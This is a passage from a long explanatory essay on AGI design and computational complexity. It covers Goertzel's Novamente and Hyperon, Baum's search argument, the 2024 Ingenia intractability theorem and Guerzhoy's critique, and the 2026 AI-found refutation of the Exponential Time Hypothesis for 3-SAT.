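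By early 2007 the results were modest. According to Goertzel, the team had written perhaps 40 per cent of the system and was mostly teaching it to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists. *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, a workshop volume that Goertzel edited with Pei Wang, reports that the system learned fetch from repeated partial rewards, using only its probabilistic logic and some simple pattern-finding in its perceptions. The experimenters left out evolutionary learning and the division of attention to show what the logic could do alone. This was a sensible way to test a component, but it could not show anything emerging from the components' interaction. Another chapter describes how the finished system was intended to behave, and predicts that self and consciousness will arise as attractors, states toward which the system's thinking keeps returning.

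Goertzel thought a working artificial infant was about a year away with a bit more funding. He suggested that computer scientists could quite possibly achieve powerful AGI by 2020, or even within five years if Novamente got enough money and everything went right. These forecasts were much too optimistic, but they depended on funding, so their failure doesn't count heavily against the design.

In 2008 the team released much of Novamente as open-source software under the name OpenCog. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) credit the Novamente project with research papers and "some limited practical deployments", especially in language processing and signal analysis. They say they started again because OpenCog was hard to use and to scale up, and because it ran much more slowly than the neural networks when two developers connected it to a neural-network library.

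The replacement, Hyperon, keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language called MeTTa. A MeTTa program can search memory for everything that fits the pattern "*x* is a robot", find that Sophia is one, and produce a new statement about her. The program is stored in the Atomspace, so other programs can inspect and rewrite it. Even the rules of reasoning can be stored there, which lets the system change more of what its designers wrote, but the designers still supply the language's interpreter and the first versions of the rules.

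Goertzel and colleagues believed that Hyperon could reach human level, and that no system centred on large language models would. Goertzel (2025) still presented it as a practical path in *OpenCog Hyperon*, at a conference in August 2025. Since then, the boldest claims of success have been about a different kind of system. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examines statements in September 2026 by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that AGI had arrived or was probably here. Both were talking about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Neither man defined AGI, but by late 2026 the best evidence that intelligent organisation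 can form without anyone writing it came from trained neural networks, where people had designed much less of the mind than Goertzel thought necessary.

### What correct decisions by designers are worth

A calculation connects the emergence view with Baum's. If only one design of n bits works, a blind search for it may take up to 2^n trials. Designers who correctly fix k of the bits reduce that number to 2^(n−k). For n = 100 and k = 60, it falls from about 1.3 × 10^30 to 2^40, or 1.1 trillion, as in the 40-bit guessing game. At a million trials a second, the search would take 13 days instead of 40 million billion years.

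The designers must set all 60 bits correctly, because a single mistake means that none of the trillion remaining designs works. If they have a 95 per cent chance of being right about each bit, independently, the chance that they are right about all of them is under 5 per cent. They could allow for up to three mistakes by also trying every way of changing one, two or three of their decisions, but this would multiply the work by about 36,000 and extend the search from 13 days to more than 1,200 years.

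Setting the conditions also doesn't shrink the search enough for a program as large as Baum's. If designers correctly fixed 99.999 per cent of its 80 million bits, the search would still have to set the other 800, and the number of possible combinations, 2^800, has 241 digits. The designers would still need useful feedback on those 800 bits, such as the results of testing modules separately, as Baum's tool does.

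Emergence could also help by making good designs common. Suppose that one in a million settings of the 40 bits the designers left open works, as might happen if the details hardly matter. A random search would then succeed after about a million trials on average, which would take one second. The brewmaster benefits from something similar, since almost any arrangement of yeast cells in the barrel will make beer. The calculation can't show whether working designs for minds are also common.

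### Finding the right conditions

The main objection to the emergence view is that designers have to find the 60 bits. If they guess blindly, they face 2^60 possible sets of conditions, and each may need 2^40 trials before they can reject it, which makes 2^100 trials again. Goertzel's experience suggests that the problem is real. His books of the 1990s contained sketches of AI designs, but he and his colleagues said in 2023 that nobody could have implemented them without making many other difficult decisions. His later theory also leaves some of the bits open, since Goertzel (2021) says in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* that several practical designs could embody it and that he is pursuing one of them, Hyperon.

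Richard Loosemore, who had attacked Baum's use of "NP-hard", argued in his chapter of the workshop volume that it can be virtually impossible to derive a complex system's behaviour from the rules that govern its parts. If intelligence is like that, designers can't reason backwards from the mind they want to the rules that would produce it. Loosemore proposed systematic experiments to discover which local mechanisms lead to which overall behaviour, but this is also a search, with people choosing the candidates.

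*Computation complexity of AGI design* conjectures that AGI programs have a high Levin–Kolmogorov complexity, which directly conflicts with the emergence view. Roughly, this complexity is the length of the instructions for generating a program plus the logarithm of their running time, using whichever instructions give the lowest total. A short set of conditions from which intelligence formed in a reasonable time would give a low total, so if the conjecture holds, no such conditions exist. The genome sets only an upper limit on the length needed. Baum estimates that 80 million bits are enough, given a womb, a childhood and a culture, but a much shorter description might also work.

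Growing a complex result from simple rules can be a separate process from finding those rules. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid of cells that each hold sixteen numbers, four for colour and opacity and twelve for whatever signals prove useful. At every step, a small neural network, identical in every cell, adjusts the cell's numbers using only those of the cell and its eight neighbours. From a single live cell, the grid can grow a picture of a lizard, although no cell is given a map of the lizard or its own position.

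The researchers found the rule that does this by search rather than writing it themselves. They ran the grid for 64 to 96 steps, compared the result with the target picture, and followed the gradient back through all the steps to adjust the network's roughly 8,000 weights. They repeated this thousands of times. The settings in their published code imply something like 10^15 FLOP in total, a small job for one graphics card. People supplied the grid, the form of the network, the target picture and the training method, and the search found the weights.

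The researchers' first rules grew the lizard, but if the grid kept running, the picture often decayed or spread out of control, because training had tested only the early steps. Training on grids that had already been running for a while made the lizard stable. When the researchers also damaged some of the lizards during training, the rule learned to regrow missing parts. Each improvement came from people noticing what the conditions lacked. The rule was also longer than a complete description of the lizard, which takes only 6,400 numbers (40 by 40 pixels, with four numbers for each pixel).

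Supporters of the emergence view can reply that designers have existing knowledge to guide their first guesses. The builders of the fluid model knew from physics what to conserve. Brain research can guide some decisions too. Hillis notes that people with damage to the area that combines the images from the two eyes have no obvious loss in their ability to think, which suggests that a designer could leave that function out. Goertzel was less hopeful about brain research in 2007, because neuroscientists did not understand higher-level thought at all. He guessed that imitating the brain would take until about 2040.

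Past failures supply bits of information only if somebody can tell why they happened. Perceptrons, simple networks of artificial neurons, caused great excitement in the 1960s after a proof that they could learn to recognise anything they were capable of recognising. Researchers then realised that this was a very limited set of things. The failure was informative because it indicated that the problem lay in what the network could represent, not in the learning rule. If Hillis's sorting programs had not worked, he would have had no such clue to the cause.

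Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network that attempts the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids turned into others and must infer the rule. AlexNot evolves short programs that reproduce the examples, and its designers guide the search with pattern-matchers that embody basic knowledge of the kind people bring to such puzzles. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Case and Danger put this on a par with the top three scores of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, though those scores came from a different, private set of puzzles. So a search guided by hand-picked assumptions can need very little computation, but AlexNot's assumptions were too few, or the wrong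 ones, for most of the puzzles.

Knowledge therefore reduces the search for conditions, so the objection is wrong if it means that designers must start from nothing. But nobody has counted how many of the necessary bits knowledge supplies, or how many are left.

### Whether "emergent" explains anything

Yudkowsky also objected to the word "emergence". He thought that calling human intelligence an emergent product of neurons firing was roughly equivalent to calling it a magical product of neurons firing, or just a product of neurons firing, because neither adjective helps anyone predict what they will or won't see. He classed the word with "phlogiston" and "élan vital", and criticised his own earlier habit of calling intelligence complex when he had no specific complex process in mind. Hillis had made much the same complaint in 1988, when he wrote that emergence in itself gives no guidance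 on how to build such a system and no insight into why it would work.

A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Seq Rerun Dreams of AI Design* defended the word "emerges", arguing that saying what something emerges from narrows the possible answers and directs attention to how it does so, though it falls far short of a complete explanation. This defence is fair only when somebody names the parts and the rules. For example, the claim that vortices emerge from collisions that conserve energy and particle number implies that the exact forces between molecules don't matter, and the model with unrealistic particles confirmed that. The claim that intelligence emerges from a large enough network rules out very little, because a supporter can answer every failure by asking for a larger network.

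Goertzel's account of the self passes this test better than most because he names a mechanism. If the system builds a self-model by detecting and storing patterns in its own behaviour, then the complete system should develop one and a copy without that process should not. The fetch experiment could not check this because most of the system was switched off.

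## The 2024 theorem that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Richard Loosemore complained in 2006 that nobody had stated the design of a mind as a mathematical problem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues did so for one approach, learning a mind from examples of human behaviour. They proved that the problem is intractable and concluded that machine learning will not produce human-level AI in the next few decades. Baum had held a similar view about compact programs but had no proof of it.

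### Dr. Ingenia's task

The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of human behaviour at will and train a program on them by any method, including methods not yet invented. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant detail. The paper also assumes that cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists, and it allows that this program may run quickly. Any remaining difficulty must be in finding the program.

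They call the task AI-by-Learning and define it with these symbols:

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* bits, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be.
- *b* is a behaviour, written as a string of *m* bits. *B* is the set of all 2^*m* behaviours, and *B_s* contains those that a person might show in situation *s*.
- *D* is the distribution from which Ingenia draws pairs of situations and behaviours.
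- *K* is the size limit, the greatest length the program may have.
- ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat chance.
- δ(*n*) is the probability with which Ingenia's method must deliver such a program.

With probability at least δ(*n*), the method has to produce a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is how often *A* does something that a person might do. The fraction on the right is how often a program that chose behaviours at random would do so. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and people might show any of 256 of them in a given situation, that fraction is 25 per cent.

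The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If situations take 1,000 bits and the power is 2, the margin is one in a million, so a program that acts like a person 25.0001 per cent of the time passes. The same rule applies to δ(*n*), so a training method that yields such a program once in a million attempts also passes. The standard is deliberately low. The paper argues that if even this task is intractable, engineers with messy data and higher ambitions must face a harder one.

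Ingenia is therefore searching for a whole program. People supply only the examples, the size limit and a language in which to write the program.

### Telling a perfect rule from noise

The hard problem behind the proof comes from Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, the 2022 theorem that would have helped Baum. Van Rooij and colleagues call their version of it Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw examples (*x*, *y*), in which *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. The solver also receives a number *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

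- Some fast program of size at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* every time.
- No program of size at most *k*, however slow, predicts *y* noticeably better than a coin toss.

The solver has to determine which of the two cases holds. The cases are very different, and anyone who already had the perfect program could confirm it with a few dozen examples. But the solver doesn't have that program, and there are about 2^*k* candidates.

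In Hirahara's construction, the perfect program, when one exists, checks certain positions in the string and answers 1 if an odd number of them hold a 1. On random strings, a guess at those positions that gets all but one right does no better than a coin toss. A local search would therefore get no guidance from near misses, like the player in the guessing game who hears only "right" or "wrong".

Hirahara proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, using reductions that make random choices. To conclude that no fast method exists, we therefore have to assume that NP ⊄ BPP, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. BPP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm using random choices can solve on every input with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists believe the assumption, though nobody has proved it. OpenAI's new method for 3-SAT does not contradict it, because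 the method still takes longer than polynomial time.

### The Ingenia theorem

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. A solver could then use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the correct behaviour, and set *K* equal to *k*. There are only two behaviours, so chance is one half.
2. Run Ingenia's method many times on fresh examples. Each run yields a program no larger than *k*.
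3. Test every program on new examples and keep the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best score is clearly above one half, and "chance" otherwise.

Suppose *n* = 100 and δ and ε are both 1/100. If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a one per cent chance of producing a program that is right at least 51 per cent of the time. The chance that a thousand runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000, and a million test examples for each program are enough to distinguish 51 per cent accuracy from 50. If no program of size *k* beats a coin toss, none of the thousand can, because Ingenia's method must produce programs within the size limit.

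The number of runs and the number of tests both grow only polynomially with *n*, so the solver would have a fast method for an NP-hard problem, with a small chance of error. If NP ⊄ BPP, no such method exists, so Ingenia's method can't exist either. This result is called the Ingenia theorem.

### "At best decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that scaling up from simple situations to those of human life will take an astronomical amount of time and data. Engineers who stop early, as all of them must, will get systems that are "at best decoys". Such systems look human in casual tests but fail strict ones, and they cite studies in which this happened. They add that someone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

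They also reject the idea of building a mind in pieces, as Baum proposed to do with his design tool. If engineers could quickly model each capacity and quickly combine the models, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out. So either modelling the capacities or combining the models must be intractable. In a 2026 article for psychologists, members of the team restated the conclusion more strongly, writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

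The theorem does not support figures like that. It rules out a method that runs in polynomial time in every case, but it doesn't give a running time for situations of any particular size. It also doesn't predict a shortage of data, although the authors say that the shortage of good training data fits their result. In Hirahara's hard cases, a number of examples proportional to the length of the short program is enough to identify a rule that works, but the solver has no quick way to compute that rule from them.

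The claim that present systems fall below even the theorem's own standard is harder still to defend. Suppose behaviours are typed replies of up to 20 characters, stored in 100 bits, which allows about 10^30 possible strings. Even if 10^18 of them were acceptable in each situation, a random string would succeed only about once in 10^12 tries. A program that always answers "I don't know" would beat chance by a wide margin, without any training, if that answer were appropriate in just one situation in a thousand. The same strategy fails in Perfect-vs-Chance, where there are two behaviours and a fixed answer may be right only half the time, so the hard cases in the proof are evidently very unlike conversation.

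Part of the paper's caution about decoys does not depend on the theorem. Bubble sort and insertion sort put a list in the same order by different steps, so an observer who sees only the sorted lists can't tell which method produced them. Likewise, a system that reproduces human answers need not reach them as people do. This is an argument against what the paper calls makeism, the belief that building cognition is enough to explain it, and it would still hold if human-level AI arrived next year.

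### One distribution or every distribution

The most important published criticism comes from the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), who points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the letter *D* stands for two different things. The original paper introduces AI-by-Learning with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in its proof *D* can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. Its appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution".

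The reduction can work only if *D* can be anything, rather than only human behaviour. This is because it gives Ingenia's method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and a method that learns human behaviour well may fail on those. But in that case AI-by-Learning is the wrong name for the problem, which is the general one of learning any quickly computable rule from examples. Guerzhoy points out that theorists have known since the 1980s that some such rules can't be learned.

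Human behaviour is much more orderly than an arbitrary distribution. Any photographs among the situations have the regular structure of natural images, and any chess moves among the behaviours mostly obey the rules of chess. The theorem's only mathematical restriction on *D* is that a computer can sample from it quickly, which doesn't require any of this order. *D* could even be a distribution in which the behaviour comes from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to undo it.

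Guerzhoy challenges the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. The proof works unchanged because it doesn't rely on any facts about people. It would therefore show that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. Either the formal problem doesn't capture what people mean by "intractable", or the proof is flawed, or engineers achieved an intractable task.

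A defender could choose the last option, or say that ImageNet is a narrow task with pictures of limited size, while the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow. Neither reply works against Guerzhoy's other example, in which the task is to say whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A short program can do this for pictures of any size by adding up the pixels. Learning the task from examples is certainly tractable, yet the proof would apply to it just as well.

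The mistake is like calling a particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to an NP-complete family. SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of logical conditions, is NP-complete, but a fast algorithm exists for puzzles in which every condition mentions only two variables. Showing that a given puzzle is hard therefore requires examining that puzzle.

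The same gap undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Ingenia's job is easier than a real engineer's because the data are clean and very little is required. It is also harder, because the method must work on distributions no human population could produce. Nobody has shown that the first difference outweighs the second.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes the theorem as a proof that, under standard assumptions, systems like today's language models cannot learn some functions that can be sampled quickly. This description is accurate, except that it omits a restriction on the length of the program. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour can be learned, and agrees with the 2024 paper that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

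### How short the program has to be

Van Rooij and colleagues describe *K* as the memory available for storing a program, and remark that Ingenia can buy more. In Hirahara's construction, enough memory makes it easy to find a program that fits the examples. If *x* has 1,000 bits, a list of 1,000 ones and zeros is enough to record which positions the rule uses. Each example gives one equation about that list, and Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a list that fits.

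There are 2^1000 such lists. By the calculation in the first section, one that fits 70,000 examples will almost certainly be right on at least 99 per cent of new cases, and a computer can find it in seconds. So if a program may be slightly longer than *n* bits, the solver can easily tell the two cases apart by computing a list and checking whether it works on new examples. The problem is hard only when *k* is smaller than that, because the solver must then find out whether the list has a shorter description, such as "every third position".

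The Ingenia theorem has the same limit, since its proof sets *K* equal to *k*. Its hard cases require the whole program to be shorter, roughly, than the description of a single situation. The programs in real systems are far longer than that. The network that learned ImageNet in 2012 had about 60 million adjustable numbers, or nearly 2 billion bits at 32 bits each, while one of its input pictures takes about 1.2 million bits, so its program was more than a thousand times as long as its input.

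The hardness results based on cryptography cover long programs. But Hirahara explains that nobody has proved this kind of learning NP-hard, and that there is strong evidence the usual kinds of reduction can't prove it. Hirahara's theorem allows programs somewhat longer than the shortest one, but only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Raising that factor to 1.01*n* would settle a famous open question, whether hardness in the worst case implies hardness on average throughout NP. A version of the Ingenia theorem for programs as large as modern networks would probably have to rest on cryptography.

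The theorem therefore covers a problem much like Baum's, which is to find a very compact program. As with the bank's lending rule, a learner can sometimes avoid the difficulty if it is allowed to use a longer program.

### What a repaired proof would need

A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical definition of it, and none exists. One could try to avoid needing a definition by proving that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary. Guerzhoy thinks such a proof would be very interesting but sees no sign of one.

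One could also look for a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and van Rooij and colleagues cite the view that people can in principle compute anything computable this way. Some of those algorithms might have results that no learner can predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people execute arbitrary algorithms. If they use only known algorithms or close variants, the training data might include Python code for each, which would probably make learning easy.

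The data might also include people's written working, which would help the learner. Without it, the task can be impossible for reasons unrelated to whether the learner could learn to think. For example, a one-time pad encrypts a message with a secret random key that is as long as the message and never reused, so no learner can predict the encrypted text without the key. One unlearnable part of human behaviour would not make AI-by-Learning intractable, because the definition requires only a small advantage over chance across all situations. A program could meet that requirement even if it failed at every encryption task.

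A repair would also have to deal with inductive bias. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner is better than the rest when averaged over all possible problems, but on any particular kind of problem some learners do far better than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small detectors across the whole picture. This suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears.

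In Perfect-vs-Chance, too, a solver who knows that the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even can use algebra instead of hopelessly trying lists of positions, if the size limit allows. There may be no comparable bias for learning human behaviour, or people may never find it, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof of either.

An extreme enough inductive bias makes the problem trivial for any single distribution. If some program generates human behaviour, as the paper assumes, then a "learner" that ignores its data and prints that program solves AI-by-Learning immediately. Nobody knows how to write this learner. Baum and the supporters of emergence disagreed about how hard it is to find it, or a less extreme learner with helpful assumptions built in. The theorem does not measure that difficulty, because it is about learners that must cope with every distribution.

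### The authors' answers

The paper's main defence is that *D* is not completely arbitrary. Guerzhoy reads both the paper and a 2023 social-media post by van Rooij as implying that the restriction to quickly sampled distributions matters. The restriction does make the theorem stronger than one about all distributions, because it shows that an ordinary computer can generate some of the hard cases. But human behaviour is one distribution in this large class, and the existence of hard ones doesn't show that human behaviour is among them.

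Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must prove that a tractable procedure for finding it exists and that they have it. This is a reasonable demand on anyone who claims certainty, but it does not help to show that AGI is out of reach. Engineers often succeed without such a proof. For example, those who trained the ImageNet network had no theorem guaranteeing that training would work.

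*Computational Brain & Behavior* published van Rooij and colleagues' paper in 2024 and Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. The van Rooij team's 2026 article for psychologists presents the theorem as settled and does not address his objection.

Guerzhoy has since argued from the history of life that the Earth, a physical system, produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe, and so thinks that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question. But these are not the only two possibilities, because the Earth had to produce minds of only one size, and Loosemore's point about growth rates applies here too. Yudkowsky's similar argument against Baum, about luck, had the advantage of relying on the steady pace of evolution instead of on P versus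 NP.

### Learning from behaviour and designing by hand

The theorem's formal problem gives Ingenia only examples of behaviour to work from. Yet "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" sometimes treats the theorem as covering every way of making a mind. It lets Ingenia use any means at all, and says that nobody can automate the creation of minds. Besides examples of behaviour, designers can use physics, the anatomy of the brain, the genome, and their own ideas about how reasoning works. Goertzel, for instance, did not derive his hand-coded rules for handling uncertain information from a sample of what people do.

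Extra information does not make every case easy. Hirahara's theorem gives the solver the complete code that generates the examples, and the problem remains NP-hard. In those cases, though, the code produces questions and answers together, so having it doesn't mean being able to answer a given question. A brain, by contrast, receives the situation first and then produces the behaviour. Under the 2024 paper's assumption that cognition is computation, an engineer who could copy the brain's program would already have a human-level program and would not need to learn one or find a shorter one.

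The goal in the theorem also differs from that of most AI developers. Ingenia's program must do what people do, including making their mistakes. A chess program that beats every grandmaster with moves no person would consider scores badly on that test. Software could do the full range of human intellectual work in ways that few people would mistake for human, and the theorem does not apply to the problem of finding such software.

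## 3-SAT: what NP-hardness rules out in practice

Both Baum and van Rooij's team inferred that a problem was out of reach in practice because it was hard in theory. The logic problem 3-SAT is a good test of that inference, because theorists treat it as the standard NP-complete problem, yet engineers solve large examples of it and its close relatives every day.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can each be true or false. Each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Here is a formula with three clauses:

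- *a* or *b* or *c*
- not *a*, or *b*, or not *c*
- not *a*, or not *b*, or *c*

Three variables have eight combinations of values, and each of these clauses rules out one. The first rules out all three variables being false, the second rules out *a* and *c* being true with *b* false, and the third rules out *a* and *b* being true with *c* false. The other five combinations are all solutions.

With n variables there are 2^n combinations, but an algorithm doesn't have to try them all. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a method from 1985 whose running time grows roughly as 1.618^n, even in the worst case. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables, ignoring smaller factors, these improvements reduce the work from 10^30 steps to 8 × 10^20 and then to 4 × 10^11. At a billion steps a second,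 a computer would finish the last of these in a few minutes. For 300 variables, even the record method could need 8 × 10^34 steps.

### Easy large formulas and hard small ones

Engineers use SAT formulas to ask, for example, whether a chip can ever reach a forbidden state. These formulas often have hundreds of thousands of variables and sometimes millions, yet modern solvers settle many of them within minutes or hours. Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which works like this:

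1. Guess a value for one variable.
2. Work out what follows. If all but one of the terms in a clause are false, the last one must be true.
3. If this forces some variable to be both true and false, trace the contradiction back to the choices that caused it.
4. Add a new clause that forbids that combination of choices, undo the guesses that led to it, and continue.

Suppose a formula with 1,000 variables contains the clauses "not *a*, or not *b*, or *c*" and "not *a*, or not *b*, or not *c*". If a solver sets *a* and *b* to true, *c* would have to be both true and false. The solver therefore learns the clause "not *a*, or not *b*", which rules out a quarter of all 2^1000 combinations, whereas a failed guess in a blind search would rule out only one.

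Random formulas are much harder for these solvers. A researcher makes one by picking three variables at random for each clause and negating each with probability 1/2. Formulas with few clauses per variable nearly always have a solution, and those with many nearly always have none. The change comes at about 4.26 clauses per variable, and near this ratio a formula with only several hundred variables can be too hard for a CDCL solver. Even these are probably not the hardest formulas of their size. Vyas and Williams (2020) found in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that when clauses are long, random formulas can be solved faster than any method then known could guarantee for the worst case.

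*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives a simple example of how structure can help. If 100 variables divide into two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, a computer can solve each group separately. It then has to try 2 × 2^50 combinations instead of 2^100. At a billion combinations a second, that takes 26 days instead of 40 trillion years. Random formulas near the critical ratio don't divide like this, because a large share of their clauses connect different groups however the variables are grouped.

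Industrial formulas rarely divide perfectly either, but their variables form clusters, with most clauses connecting variables in the same cluster, probably because engineers build chips and programs out of parts. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) reviews attempts to explain solvers' speed by this kind of structure. Clusters within clusters predict running times fairly well, but the theorems that would explain why rely on unrealistic assumptions. Researchers have also considered treewidth, which measures how far a formula's connections are from forming a simple branching tree. Low treewidth guarantees a fast solution, but many industrial formulas have high treewidth and solvers handle them anyway. So researchers know that structure matters but can't fully explain which structure.

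Some orderly formulas are also hard. A formula that encodes the search for a good cipher's secret key describes a modular circuit, and solvers fail on it. If designing a mind were NP-hard, we would still have to find out whether the particular case resembled a chip, a random formula or a cipher.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Until recently, the standard statement of how hard 3-SAT is in the worst case was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Better algorithms had lowered the base of the exponential from 2 to 1.307, but ETH implied that it could not get arbitrarily close to 1.

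ETH is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's AI had refuted it. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the new algorithm's running time is

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The first factor is a polynomial and matters little. In the second, O stands for a constant multiple. The exponent grows with n, but as a fraction of n it shrinks toward zero, so for large enough n the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps, for any c > 0. The fraction shrinks very slowly: if the constant were 1, the exponent would be 0.71n for a million variables and 0.36n for 10^100.

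Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) separately refutes ETH. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens (fragments of text). Both companies also published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had believed ETH largely because decades of work had failed to find a better algorithm. Its refutation is a reason to be careful with any claim, including Baum's, that a hard-looking search has no shortcut.

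Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's two methods with a small formula, "*a* or *b*" and "*b* or *c*". The method counts solutions, and this formula has five. The two clauses share *b*, so the solver can't count each clause's solutions separately and multiply. Instead, it introduces a number T, treats true as 1 and false as 0, and replaces *b* in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T) × *b* + T × *c*. At T = 0 this is the original formula. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "*c* or *c*", and the clauses no longer share a variable. The first then has three solutions and the second has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. As T changes, the total follows a straight line, whose slope at T = 1 is −2. Following the line back to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count. In larger formulas the line becomes a more complicated curve, and working out its slopes takes much of the effort.

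Neither company's algorithm is useful for solving actual formulas. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant were 3, OpenAI's general bound would beat trying every combination only above about 10^126 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm but still estimated that it would need about 2^8,600,000,000 variables to overtake the best older methods on general formulas. He also proved, in a simplified model of the running time, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can overtake them below about 2^6000 variables. Fortnow and Gasarch predict that no version will ever beat CDCL in practice.

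The speed-up doesn't extend to all of NP either. It covers the problem of choosing as few points as possible in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that if the chosen points must also be connected to each other, the natural translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, and the extra variables add more running time than the new algorithm saves. Fortnow and Gasarch note that, for a similar reason, it doesn't improve on the best algorithms for subset sum or for finding the shortest round trip, which still take about 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps.

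Many results about the hardness of other problems assumed ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a large number of them still hold, in only slightly weaker form, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed this hypothesis in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with it.

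NP-hardness results still stand, because they never depended on ETH and P versus NP remains open. But we can no longer read "NP-hard" as "needs exponential time", which was never strictly correct. For example, finding the fewest points that touch every link in a network is NP-hard even if the network can be drawn without crossing links, yet theorists have known since around 1980 how to solve that case in about 2^√n steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The new results show that 3-SAT, which theorists had used as their model of exponential difficulty, does not need exponential time either.

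### A program of 80 million bits

The refutation doesn't speed up a blind search for Baum's program of the mind, which he estimates at 80 million bits. OpenAI's algorithm reads the clauses and rewrites them, which a blind search can't do, so blind search would be just as slow even if P equalled NP.

To use the new algorithm, somebody would first have to write a test for a mind as a 3-SAT formula, with variables for the program's bits and for the intermediate results as the program runs. Fortnow and Gasarch report Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that if a simple computer can check a candidate in T steps, the new result guarantees an answer to the search within 2^O(T (log log T)^3 / √log T) steps. But T is the length of the check, not of the program. A serious test of intelligence would take far more than 80 million steps, so this guarantee would be worse than trying every program.

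Suppose, generously, that 80 million variables were enough. The table shows how much work different growth rates would imply:

| Growth in the number of steps | Steps for n = 80 million | Digits in that number |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n, trying everything | 2^80,000,000 | 24 million |
| The new bound, with a hidden constant of 1 | about 2^54,400,000 | 16 million |
| 1.307^n, the earlier record | about 2^30,900,000 | 9.3 million |
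| 2^√n | about 2^8,944 | 2,693 |
| 2^(fourth root of n) | about 2^95 | 29 |

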